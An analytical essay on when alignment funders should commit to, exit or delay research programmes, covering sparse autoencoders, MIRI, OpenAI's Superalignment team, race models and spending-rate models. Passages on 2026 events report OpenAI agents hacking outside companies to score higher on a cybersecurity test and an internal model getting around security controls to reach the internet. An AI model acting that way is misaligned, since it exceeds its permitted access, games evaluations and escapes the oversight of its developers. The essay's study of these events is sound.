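A funder may be able to keep the option to restart a programme by paying for a small core of staff instead of the whole programme. In the example above, a core that costs 0.1 a year and saves the set-up cost of 4 is worth keeping if the chance of restarting within the year is above 2.5%. This assumes that the core staff don't spend their time lobbying for the programme's return, and that they can preserve everything a restart would need. A couple of people could probably do that for a body of theory but not for a large experimental team.

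### How a field gets stuck

Lock-in happens when people across a field keep using an approach because everyone else does, even though another would now work better. This can happen even when each person chooses sensibly. Students learn the methods their supervisors know. Shared software lets a newcomer get results from the established method within weeks, while a rival method might need a year of preparation. Benchmarks then measure progress by criteria taken from the established method. Funders ask experts what is promising, and most of those experts trained in the established method. If a company has built a product around the method, dropping it also puts revenue at risk.

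Suppose the usual method gives each group two good results a year. A rival method would give each group three if twenty groups shared its tools, but would give only one to the first group that tries it. No group will switch alone, although all of them would gain by switching together. A funder can solve this problem by paying several groups to try the rival method at once, but it can also create the problem by paying twenty groups to use the same method.

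A field may be locked in if people continued a programme after its results had turned negative, or never checked an assumption that would have been easy to check. Money and specialised staff are weaker evidence of lock-in, because good programmes have them too. An exit is timely if it follows relevant evidence without much delay, and premature if it comes before anybody has that evidence.

### Sparse autoencoders

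Interpretability researchers first tried to understand neural networks by studying individual neurons, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image model Inception v1, for example, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) argued that individual neurons were therefore not a natural unit for people to understand.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Researchers tried to separate these concepts with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite the first network's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. The researchers hoped each feature would stand for one concept.

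Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in April 2024 that scaling up sparse autoencoders was one of its two main goals. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Gemma Scope, a free collection of these autoencoders for every layer of two of the company's models and some layers of a third. Training the collection took more than a fifth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-3. The release helped researchers who could not afford to train their own and made sparse autoencoders the cheapest thing for them to study.

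#### Google DeepMind's retreat

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a test of whether the method was useful for detecting users' harmful intentions, including in prompts disguised with jailbreaks that the detector had never seen. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others. They compared the method with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the network's activity.

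The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used one feature from a sparse autoencoder could not fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

This result alone would not have made Smith and colleagues change course, but other groups had also found that sparse autoencoders did badly on practical tasks. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods achieved similar results even where sparse autoencoders had looked promising. The DeepMind team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. It still used them for tasks such as finding faults in datasets, and said it might return to the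 research if somebody made significant progress on the method's main problems. By December 2025, when it published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve more directly.

The team exited in good time. Eleven months after calling the method a main goal, it compared the method fairly with an alternative that took fewer resources and acted on the result. Later evidence supports the decision. In an artificial test where the true features were known, sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*).

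#### The return to neurons

The field may also have moved away from studying neurons for the wrong reason. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce the original evidence, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread it. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. It was the only such circuit they ever showed, and he knows of no other published example. He now thinks it was ordinary generalisation. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he also says that the neuron for cats and cars was detecting a V shape that both have.

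In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. His preliminary estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, is that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs. The 90% figure depends on where he draws the line between one job and two.

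Other researchers have since found partial support. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, reports that people can describe neurons concisely and predict what they will do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. *Part 2* reports that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained tools do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

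The dispute continues. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many as the smallest, so it may still be much harder to understand even if each neuron is clear.

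The evidence suggests some lock-in across the field, but it does not show the sunk-cost fallacy. Most neurons looked incomprehensible with the tools of 2023, so it was reasonable to study something else. But a research programme depended on a few examples that few people rechecked, and much of the money went into improving the replacement for neurons. Rechecking a sample of neurons in each new generation of models would have cost very little in comparison.

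There is now a risk of the opposite mistake, abandoning an approach too early. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term attempt to break models down into understandable parts to work that should help safety now or within 6 to 18 months. He gives good reasons, including recent incidents and models that do more of their thinking without writing it down. But if Cammarata is right, two of the largest teams have turned away from full reverse-engineering just as it was becoming easier. It is too early to call this premature, particularly since Goodfire is still pursuing the idea.

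### MIRI's theoretical programme

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent about ten years on the mathematics of ideal reasoning. Its 2014 agent foundations agenda covered how a perfectly rational agent should make decisions, trust its successors and assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not proved. In 2016, MIRI published logical induction, which solves a version of the last problem.

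Outsiders found this work hard to judge. In 2016, the funder now called Coefficient Giving gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about the research. In 2017, it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside machine learning researcher had praised logical induction. In 2020, it gave another $7.7 million over two years.

In 2017, MIRI started a second, mostly secret programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020, it announced that this programme had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. The agent foundations group continued until 2024, when MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. The group then left because MIRI's leaders no longer thought there was enough time for the group's research to succeed. Some members carried on independently.

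MIRI seems to have ended the second programme at the right time. It stopped after about three years, although it had received its largest grant from this funder only months earlier and could have afforded to continue. Because the work was secret, outsiders can't check whether MIRI was right to abandon it.

The end of the agent foundations group is harder to classify. No result had shown that the theory was wrong, but MIRI's leaders had changed their estimate of the time left, which is a good reason to end slow research if the new estimate is correct. However, now that AI can prove theorems quickly, people who can state the right conjectures are probably more valuable than they were in 2024. The exit would look premature if the group had dispersed completely, but the field kept much of the expertise despite losing the institution. MIRI was clearly able to change course even after ten years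 on one agenda, since it started a second programme, closed it and then changed its whole strategy.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, to be led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team's goal was to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, largely by building an AI system that could do alignment research. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement, spread over the four years.

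In December 2023, the team published its first major result, on weak-to-strong supervision. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised the much stronger GPT-4, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. OpenAI also set up a $10 million grant programme for outside researchers.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team just over ten months after forming it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it would integrate the work into its other research teams.

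OpenAI ended its announced four-year programme prematurely. Less than a year had passed, the early results were encouraging, and nobody had found that the problem was hopeless or already solved. The team ended because of a conflict over priorities. If OpenAI was locked in to anything, it was to its products, which had customers and revenue and could always use more chips.

Research on the team's problems continued after it broke up. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks, and Anthropic's AI agents worked on the same weak-to-strong problem in 2026. OpenAI also continued alignment research, including the training against scheming that it tested in 2025. But when a team breaks up, its members need time to find new jobs and rebuild their tools, and these researchers also lost a claim on computing power that few other employers could have matched.

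### Terms that keep exit cheap

A funder can make a commitment easier to reverse by writing an exit into the contract. Suppose a grant of 10 pays 3 in the first year and the other 7 only after a review. If the news is bad and the funder stops, it keeps 70% of the money. With a 10% chance of deployment within the year, starting now is better under the formula for V if the programme would prevent harm worth more than 4 times its cost. If the funder had to pay all 10 at the beginning, the threshold would be 11 times the cost.

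The gain depends on the funder stopping when the news is bad. If it stops only half the time, it saves 35% on average, and the figure rises to 7.5.

Another advantage of fixing the grounds for stopping in advance, as Adner and Levinthal advise, is that neither side yet knows whom the rule will hurt. The rule should specify a result, a date and who makes the decision, which should not be the programme's manager or the member of staff who recommended the grant. The simplest rule is that funding ends on the date unless somebody makes a fresh case for it, because people tend to let a programme continue when stopping it requires a decision.

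A good rule compares the research with a simpler alternative. For example, a method can clearly fail the condition "Beat a linear probe at detecting harmful requests by March." Researchers could hardly have failed "Make substantial progress on sparse autoencoders," because they could always improve some measure of the autoencoders. Theory is harder to test this way, but a funder could ask whether the group has stated a conjecture that outsiders consider relevant to real training, or whether anyone outside the group has used its results.

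Strict rules also have drawbacks. Good researchers may refuse a post that could vanish after a year, and those who accept may choose safe problems that produce something by the review date. Guaranteeing several months of pay after a stop helps with the first problem. If the 10 in the example includes 1 for this pay, the funder recovers 60% instead of 70%, and the figure for V rises from 4 to 5 times the cost, which is still much better than 11. A funder may also find it easier to end a grant when doing so doesn't leave people without an income. A funder can reduce the second problem by letting a team propose a new aim at the review, as long as the new aim competes with other applications.

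Funders can also make commitments easier to reverse by paying for people and methods separately. A three-year fellowship lets a researcher abandon a failing method without losing a salary, while a three-year grant for the method gives the researcher a reason to defend it. The contract can require the team to publish its data, software and negative results so that others can restart the work later without repeating all of it. A funder that drops a method can also say what would make it return to that method, as Google DeepMind's team did.

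When the danger is that a sponsor will leave too easily, the terms should make exit harder. OpenAI's pledge of computing specified a share and a four-year period, but it set no quarterly amounts and named no outsider to check the deliveries. To make such a promise credible, a company could publish a schedule, let an auditor confirm each delivery, and agree to pay for the same amount of computing at an independent institute if it falls behind.

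## How do rivals and other funders change the value of waiting?

The factory owner could wait a year for news about prices because nobody else could build her factory. Standard option theory assumes a sole owner like her, who loses only a year's income by waiting. If a rival can act first and take the market, the owner may get good news but have nothing left to invest in.

In that example, waiting was worth 773 and building at once was worth 600. If there is a chance p that a rival builds during the year and leaves her with nothing, waiting is worth (1 − p) × 773, so she should build now if p is above 22%. But the rival can do the same calculation. If each expects the other to build, both want to build slightly earlier, until being first is no better than being second. Economists call this preemption. If the loser gets nothing, preemption can make both firms return to the NPV rule.

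Helen Weeds showed in 2002 that two rivals may both delay investing, despite competing with each other, if the technology is uncertain enough. An alignment funder needs to know whether AI companies are more likely to rush or to hold back, because their pace largely determines how long the funder can wait.

### A race with a shared catastrophe

David Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has two players, who could be companies or countries, each deciding when to deploy AGI. More research time makes deployment safer. After τ years of safety research, the chance that the system is aligned is

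π(τ) = 1 − e^(−λτ),

where λ is the speed at which researchers learn. If λ is 0.5, the chance is 39% after one year, 63% after two and 90% after about 4.6. The player who deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are

Leader = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D.

- V is the value of an aligned system.
- S is the follower's share of that value, which Tan expects to be close to zero.
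- D is the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe.
- I is the cost of deploying, which only the leader pays.

The follower suffers the catastrophe too, so the term (1 − π) × D is the same in both payoffs and cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following if V is above

V_P = I / [(1 − 2S) × π].

D does not appear in this threshold, so a worse catastrophe does nothing to delay deployment. But the leader's own expected payoff is positive only if V is above

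V_S = [I + (1 − π) × D] / [(1 − S) × π].

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region" because players deploy there even though they expect to lose by doing so. A planner who counted both players' losses would require an even higher V, at least [I + 2(1 − π) × D]/π.

Suppose I is 10, D is 200, the chance of alignment is 80% and the follower gets nothing. The players race once V passes 12.5, although deployment is not worthwhile for the leader below 62.5 or for the two together below 112.5. If V is 50, deploying first is worth 40 − 40 − 10 = −10, while letting the rival deploy is worth −40, so each player prefers to deploy first. Doubling D to 400 raises the leader's break-even value to 112.5 but leaves the racing threshold at 12.5, which widens the range of V in which the players race even though the leader expects a loss.

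The pressure to race grows if a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If the rival's chance of alignment is only 70%, following is worth −60 instead of −40. The player that most fears catastrophe and most trusts its own methods therefore has the strongest reason to race. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) defends Anthropic's position by arguing that stopping alone is a bad bet if AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic hurries and a 60% chance when somebody else does.

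### When holding back can still make sense

The size of the catastrophe cancels out of the comparison only because Tan assumes that the rival would otherwise deploy an equally dangerous system. It would matter if the rival were further behind and safety research had raised the chance of alignment to 90% by the time the rival deployed. With V at 50, leading now would then be worth 30 − 0.2 × D and following later would be worth −0.1 × D, so holding back would be better if D were above 300.

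Tan's comparison also leaves out the case where neither player deploys. If that case is worth zero to both, a player confident that the rival will hold back should hold back too, because deploying is worth −10. In the suicide region, each player deploys only because it expects the other to. Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in a 2025 model for the research organisation RAND that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed the benefit of being first. Tan replies that their model describes the decision before a race starts, whereas Tan's describes a race already under way.

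Monitoring could create trust. Tan expects reliable monitoring to let a leader slow down while its rival is far behind, but expects a sprint once both are close to deploying. Sharing the prize would reduce that danger. In the example, promising the follower 44% of the value would raise the racing threshold to the planner's 112.5. A penalty for deploying an unsafe system would have the same effect if the leader had to put up twice the cost of the catastrophe in advance. Tan accepts that this is impossible for a global disaster.

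The model does not calculate the value of waiting. V follows the same kind of random path as in McDonald and Siegel's formula, but its volatility does not affect the thresholds because Tan compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment. We can therefore use the model to explain why rivalry reduces the reward for waiting, but not to calculate how many months of waiting would still be worthwhile.

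It also assumes that safety research advances automatically over time at a speed nobody chooses, but an alignment funder can change that speed. In the example, research that raised the chance of alignment from 80% to 90% would lower the leader's break-even value from 62.5 to 33.3, while the racing threshold would fall only from 12.5 to 11.1. The players would still race in nearly all the same cases, but they would expect to lose by racing over a much smaller range of values.

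### Work that others will pay for

Companies in a race still pay for alignment research when their products need it. A model that deceives customers or attacks other people's computers costs its developer money, so the developer should spend on safety until another dollar would earn as much if spent on capabilities. If a philanthropist pays for the same work, the company can spend less on it and put the money into capabilities instead.

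A funder should count only the work that would not have happened otherwise. Suppose a million dollars of current-system work produces 3 units of value and a million dollars of preparatory work produces 1. If companies would have done 80% of the current-system work anyway, funding it adds 0.6 units. If only 10% of the preparatory work would have happened anyway, funding it adds 0.9 units, even though its total value is a third as large.

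Often a company would eventually do the same work without a grant, so the grant only makes it happen sooner. Fixing today's model a year sooner may be worth nearly as much as the fix itself, because the model will soon be out of use. Developing a method a year sooner is worth little if nobody needs it until 2035, unless other research builds on it.

Funding some work on current systems is much less likely to displace company spending. A company can't supply an independent check of its own safety claims. It also has little commercial reason to look for failures that customers never notice, or to pay for basic research that its competitors can use for free. The work that companies neglect also changes over time. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams have both turned away from full reverse-engineering, so a grant for it now probably displaces less company spending than it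 would have in 2024.

Philanthropists can also displace each other. Suppose a project costs 10 and each of two funders values the result at 15, whoever pays. A funder who pays now gains 5. If a year's delay reduces the result's value to 13.5, waiting is worth 13.5 if the other funder pays in the meantime and 3.5 if not. Waiting is therefore better if the other funder is more than 15% likely to pay. If both reason this way, the project starts late even though either would have paid for it. Two funders with the same goals can avoid this delay by telling each other their plans, since neither gains from making the other pay. The economist Philip Trammell criticises models with a single funder for leaving out how others respond.

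### Effort that warning signs would have prompted

Safety work might also displace other safety work by preventing the incidents that would have motivated it. Visible failures worry companies and governments, so they spend more on safety. When that spending prevents some failures, they worry less and cut back. If spending does respond this way, a funder who makes current models behave better will lead companies and governments to spend less on safety than they otherwise would have.

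The size of the effect depends on how strongly people react. Suppose a unit of safety effort prevents b incidents, and each incident prompts others to add a units of effort. Once everybody has adjusted, a grant of G raises total effort by

G / (1 + a × b).

If $1 million prevents half an incident and each incident prompts $2 million of effort, the grant adds $500,000. If each incident prompts $8 million, it adds only $200,000. In this simple version the grant always adds something. It could do harm only if a visible failure would have prompted something much more valuable than extra spending, such as a treaty.

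The argument doesn't apply to work that leaves the number of visible failures unchanged, such as long-run theory or tools for verifying a treaty. Tests that expose hidden failures add to the warning signs. The loop also stops working once an AI system could take over, because the next failure might leave nobody able to respond, so companies would need working safeguards before then. It would be reckless to leave known faults in today's models in order to alarm politicians, since nobody can choose how large the resulting incident will be.

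Tan's model contradicts the first step of this loop, predicting that a warning shot will do little to slow the race unless it leads to new penalties or a way to share the prize. The events of 2026 fit neither view completely, because warning signs prompted effort but no leading company left the race. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei later gave the hack as one of his two main reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. There is less evidence for the other half of the loop, in which companies relax when incidents become rarer.

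### How six weeks became three days

A company that delays a dangerous system gives everyone else more time to do alignment research first. In the earlier example with five equally likely arrival years, a three-year project that started now finished in time in two cases out of five. If companies delayed every arrival date by a year, it would finish in time in three. Starting the project a year later would also be easier to justify, because its value would have to rise by only half instead of doubling.

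Companies have announced much shorter delays. Anthropic postponed the start of one pretraining run from November to January. It will extend the delay if safety progress by then is not good enough, ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei also promised, as an experiment, that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

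The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in starting one training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Most of the difference comes from research that continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can keep improving algorithms and training data, with help from the models they already have, so a run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls this build-up an algorithmic overhang. A 42-day delay would set progress back by roughly two to three days if research continued at about 94% of its usual speed, compared with the full 42 days if all research stopped.

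The 14-day wait is shorter but could have a larger effect, because it would apply to every new frontier model. It also slows research directly, because developers can't use the best available AI to build its successor until the wait ends. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the wait's effect on when superintelligence arrives.

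| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

These figures all come from versions of one model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also depend on the waiting period staying in force throughout AI's rapid improvement, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Olle Häggström, who wants companies to stop altogether, calls the 14 days far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude remain before the critical point, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks.

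Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a company has given up. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outside evaluators with employee-level access could answer that, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

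### What fills the time

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive or cheat in ways worth studying, and nobody had a good answer to what researchers would do with the extra time. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use it to advance alignment. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, which would require an agreement with China. On either view, a delay of a few days or weeks is far too short.

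The work Anthropic's staff do during the delay could matter more than the delay itself. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to alignment and related projects. If this raised the amount of alignment research by just 10% for six weeks, it would add the equivalent of 4.2 days of ordinary research, compared with the two to three days that the delay adds to the calendar. The extra research could also continue after January.

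A delay is worth much less if the company does no safety research during it. Tan's safety function would overstate the value of such a delay because it assumes that research continues. Only outsiders would make progress, and a rival might catch up. With the commenter's figures of 80% and 60%, a delay that made a less careful rival 5 percentage points more likely to get there first would raise the chance of a bad outcome by 1 point. The delay would be worthwhile only if the company used it to reduce the risk by more than 1 point. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls and should use the extra time to build them. He also wanted slowdowns across all the leading companies that outsiders could verify.

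The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a rule for how companies would use the time. They would have to spend perhaps 25% of their computing on safety research. Another 70% would go to serving customers, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with a few exceptions, so one that secretly used the safety share for capabilities would be giving its discoveries to competitors. The group also thinks that time gained late is worth more than time gained early, because stronger AI can help with the research. This fits Bostrom's case for a late pause.

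Even under a good rule, preparatory work could still depend on philanthropy during a slowdown, because the AI Futures Project warns that limits on near-term risk may not give companies enough reason to do long-run alignment research. Funders could also pay for the monitoring tools that a slowdown would need. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that society may need "the option to buy time" and lacks the tools to slow the whole industry. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could already impose a slowdown with little preparation, but that more preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. Paying for those tools now resembles buying a real option, because a government that has them can still choose not to use them.

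## How should a budget be divided over time?

A funder with a view on arrival dates, research costs and carry-over still has to decide what share of its money to spend this year. Estimates of that share from a few models range from zero to more than a third, mostly because of different assumptions about when AGI will arrive and what money will be worth afterwards.

### Dickens's two models

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Michael Dickens, 2021) models donors who decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invest the rest. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research will make it safe. In the model, everybody dies if AGI arrives before the donors have paid for enough research. If they have paid for enough, they can spend their remaining money on other good things.

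If AGI has an even chance of arriving by about 2050, these donors should spend at most about 3% of their capital a year. If the median date is a century away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. If it is only ten years away, they should spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% a year after that.

These low figures depend on what money is worth after AGI. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave leftover money no value, and the donors then spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes all of it. The 5% ceiling therefore doesn't apply to a funder who expects its savings to be useless once superintelligence exists.

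Dickens now expects this himself. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) assumes that his money will stop mattering once AI transforms the world, and that he wants to give the same amount every year until then. If the transformation were certain to come in five years, he would give 20% of his starting wealth each year, and if in ten, 10%. If both dates are equally likely, he applies each plan to half of his money, giving 15% a year for five years and 5% a year for the next five. In general, the share to give in year T is the sum of p(t)/t over every possible arrival year t from T onwards, where p(t) is the chance of arrival in year t. With a median arrival time of seven years, he should give about 20% in the first year.

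The rule reacts strongly to very early dates. If arrival were equally likely after one year and after ten, the first year's gift would be 55% of the budget. But a donor can't use the rule to decide whether waiting is worthwhile. Dickens spreads his giving evenly because early gifts compound and late ones benefit from better information, and he is unsure which matters more. He also leaves out investment returns. He generally expects 5% a year after inflation, which would make little difference. A commenter on his post expects 50% to 100% a year from funds that bet on AI, but Dickens replies that a few very good years are no reason to expect more of them.

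### Stocks of research and influence

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a much more detailed model, with around 40 inputs. One funder controls all the money for AI safety, M, and uses it to build up two stocks. Research, R, covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence, I, is the funder's power to affect how companies develop AGI, for example through personal contacts or new policies. With the values that Cook guessed for the inputs, the stocks change like this:

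dM/dt = r × M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

dI/dt = x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 × c − 0.25 × I

Here x_R and x_I are yearly spending on research and influence, in millions of dollars. The growth rate of savings, r, starts at 20% and falls towards 8.5%. The factor c falls as more people compete for influence over AI companies. Research depreciates at 3% a year and influence at 25%, so half of any influence is gone in under three years.

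The small exponents make it wasteful to spend a lot at once. Ignoring research that goes out of date, spending $100 million on research in each of two years adds 62% more to the stock than spending $200 million in one year.

The two stocks together determine preparedness, S. If AGI arrives, the chance that it goes well is

Q = 1 / [1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀))].

The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness rises. S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success, and l sets how quickly the chance rises around that level. If l is 1 and S₀ is 5, raising preparedness from 1 to 2 adds 3 percentage points to the chance of success, raising it from 4.5 to 5.5 adds 24, and raising it from 8 to 9 adds 3.

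A funder that can soon reach the steep part of the curve should spend fast to get there, and one that can't should save until it can. When Cook and Corlouer gave the funder in their model a tenth of the money, it saved at first. With ten times the money, it spent a much larger share.

The best average spending for 2022 to 2030, as a share of capital per year, depends on the date of AGI and on how hard it is to make AGI safe:

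| Median date of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

If AGI is close, a funder should spend faster on a harder problem, because savings have little time to grow. If AGI is decades away, the funder should spend more slowly on a harder problem, because extra spending has little effect until the total is large, and saving gives the money time to grow.

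Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year at the time. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raised the chance of success by 1.6% to 39% in relative terms. The gain was largest when AGI was close and smallest when it was far away and the problem was hard.

#### A warning before AGI

The main results assume that AGI arrives without warning. In another version, the funder hears a "fire alarm" and knows that AGI is coming soon. The result improves by 36% if the funder can spend 10% of its money during a six-month warning, and by 56% if it can spend 20% during a year's warning.

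The prospect of a warning also raises the best rate of spending before it, which surprised Cook and Corlouer. One likely reason is that earlier research makes research during the warning more productive. In the model, doubling the stock of research built up before the warning raises the output of research during it by 23%. Doubling the money spent during the warning raises that output by only 3.5%, because Cook expected that by then only a few people, perhaps inside the leading company, could do useful work.

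#### Which inputs matter

Spending should be faster if other catastrophes are more likely, if returns diminish less, or if influence is scarce and research can't replace it. It should be slower if savings grow more slowly, but it should still outpace their growth. Spending should be faster both when research is highly serial and when it is easy to divide among many people. Cook and Corlouer had not expected the result for serial research and left it for later work.

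In November 2022, Cook let nearly all the inputs vary at random and looked for a simple plan that did well on average. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These figures come from few samples. They are close to the top of Dickens's 2021 range and far below 35%, partly because a constant rate has to work in futures where AGI takes many decades.

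### Errors and outdated inputs

After a quick read, Trammell thought the model was largely on the right track for someone who controls the entire AI safety budget, but that its mistakes were large enough to make its numbers unreliable. His main example was that the relative value of spending after the alarm rather than before it seemed to depend on the unit used to measure money.

In the formula, research spending has an exponent of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it. The lower exponent is meant to represent worse returns, but whether it does depends on the unit of money. If $100 million is entered in millions, as 100, it produces 4.0 units of research a year before the alarm and 1.3 after it, so late spending is about a third as productive as early spending. If the same sum is entered in billions, as 0.1, it produces 0.5 before and 0.9 after, so late spending is almost twice as productive.

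Cook replied that the main results include no spending after the alarm, and that measuring spending in millions of dollars kept the effect in the intended direction. He proposed using the same exponent in both periods and multiplying the late returns by a separate factor. This error therefore doesn't affect the table above, but the improvements of 36% and 56% still depend on an arbitrary unit. Cook also had not yet checked Trammell's other points. At least one figure is inconsistent, since the gain over 4% spending for a medium problem and a 2040 median is around 30% in the text but 14.9% in the table of results.

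Some of the inputs have also aged badly:

| Input | Value in 2022 | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Money for AI safety | At least $4 billion | More than half of the wealth behind this estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company collapsed weeks later. AI fortunes have since made the potential total much larger. |
| Median date of AGI | 2040, from the forecasting site Metaculus | Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to automate AI research in 2027, though Ord's median is 2038 and the LEAP panel's is 2050. |
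| Returns to late research | Very low | Funders can already buy research from AI agents. |

The first two changes favour faster spending than the model's 2022 results did, at least for a funder who expects early arrival. The third could favour saving, and updating a number in the model would understate its effect. Cook assumed that money would buy very little research at the end because there would be few people to hire. If money can buy research done by AI instead, the model omits the main reason to save.

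A funder can set a reasonable spending rate without an exact AI timeline. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared a forecast with a median of 2027 with one of 2039. A funder who was almost certain of one forecast and then switched to the other could improve the chance of success by 20–40%, in relative terms, by changing the spending plan to match. Changing the plan after moving from 40% to 60% confidence in either forecast gained very little. On this evidence, a funder who already takes both early and late dates seriously can keep the same plan when a forecaster moves the median by a few months.

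### An illustrative split

None of these models separates work on current systems from preparatory work. A simpler calculation with made-up numbers can. Suppose a unit of research is worth 1 if it suits the decisive system and is ready in time.

- **Preparatory work** is worth its fit, q, the chance that work done now suits the system that companies eventually build. Let q be 0.4.
- **Saving** is worth (1 − h) × k × f. The arrival risk, h, is 0.3. The research multiplier, k, is how much research a saved dollar buys later relative to now, and is 1.5. The feasible share, f, is the share of the needed work that can still be finished in time if it starts later, and is 0.3. Saving is therefore worth 0.7 × 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.315.
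- **Current-system work** is worth its carry-over to the decisive system plus its immediate benefit to today's users. With 0.25 for the first and 0.1 for the second, it is worth 0.35.

Returns on each route diminish because the best projects get money first. If they didn't, the whole budget should go to preparatory work, which has the highest value. Suppose each route returns its value, v, times the square root of its share of the budget, x. Its marginal return is then v/(2√x). The split is best when the marginal return is the same for all three routes, so each share should be proportional to v². That gives 42% to preparatory work, 26% to saving and 32% to current-system work.

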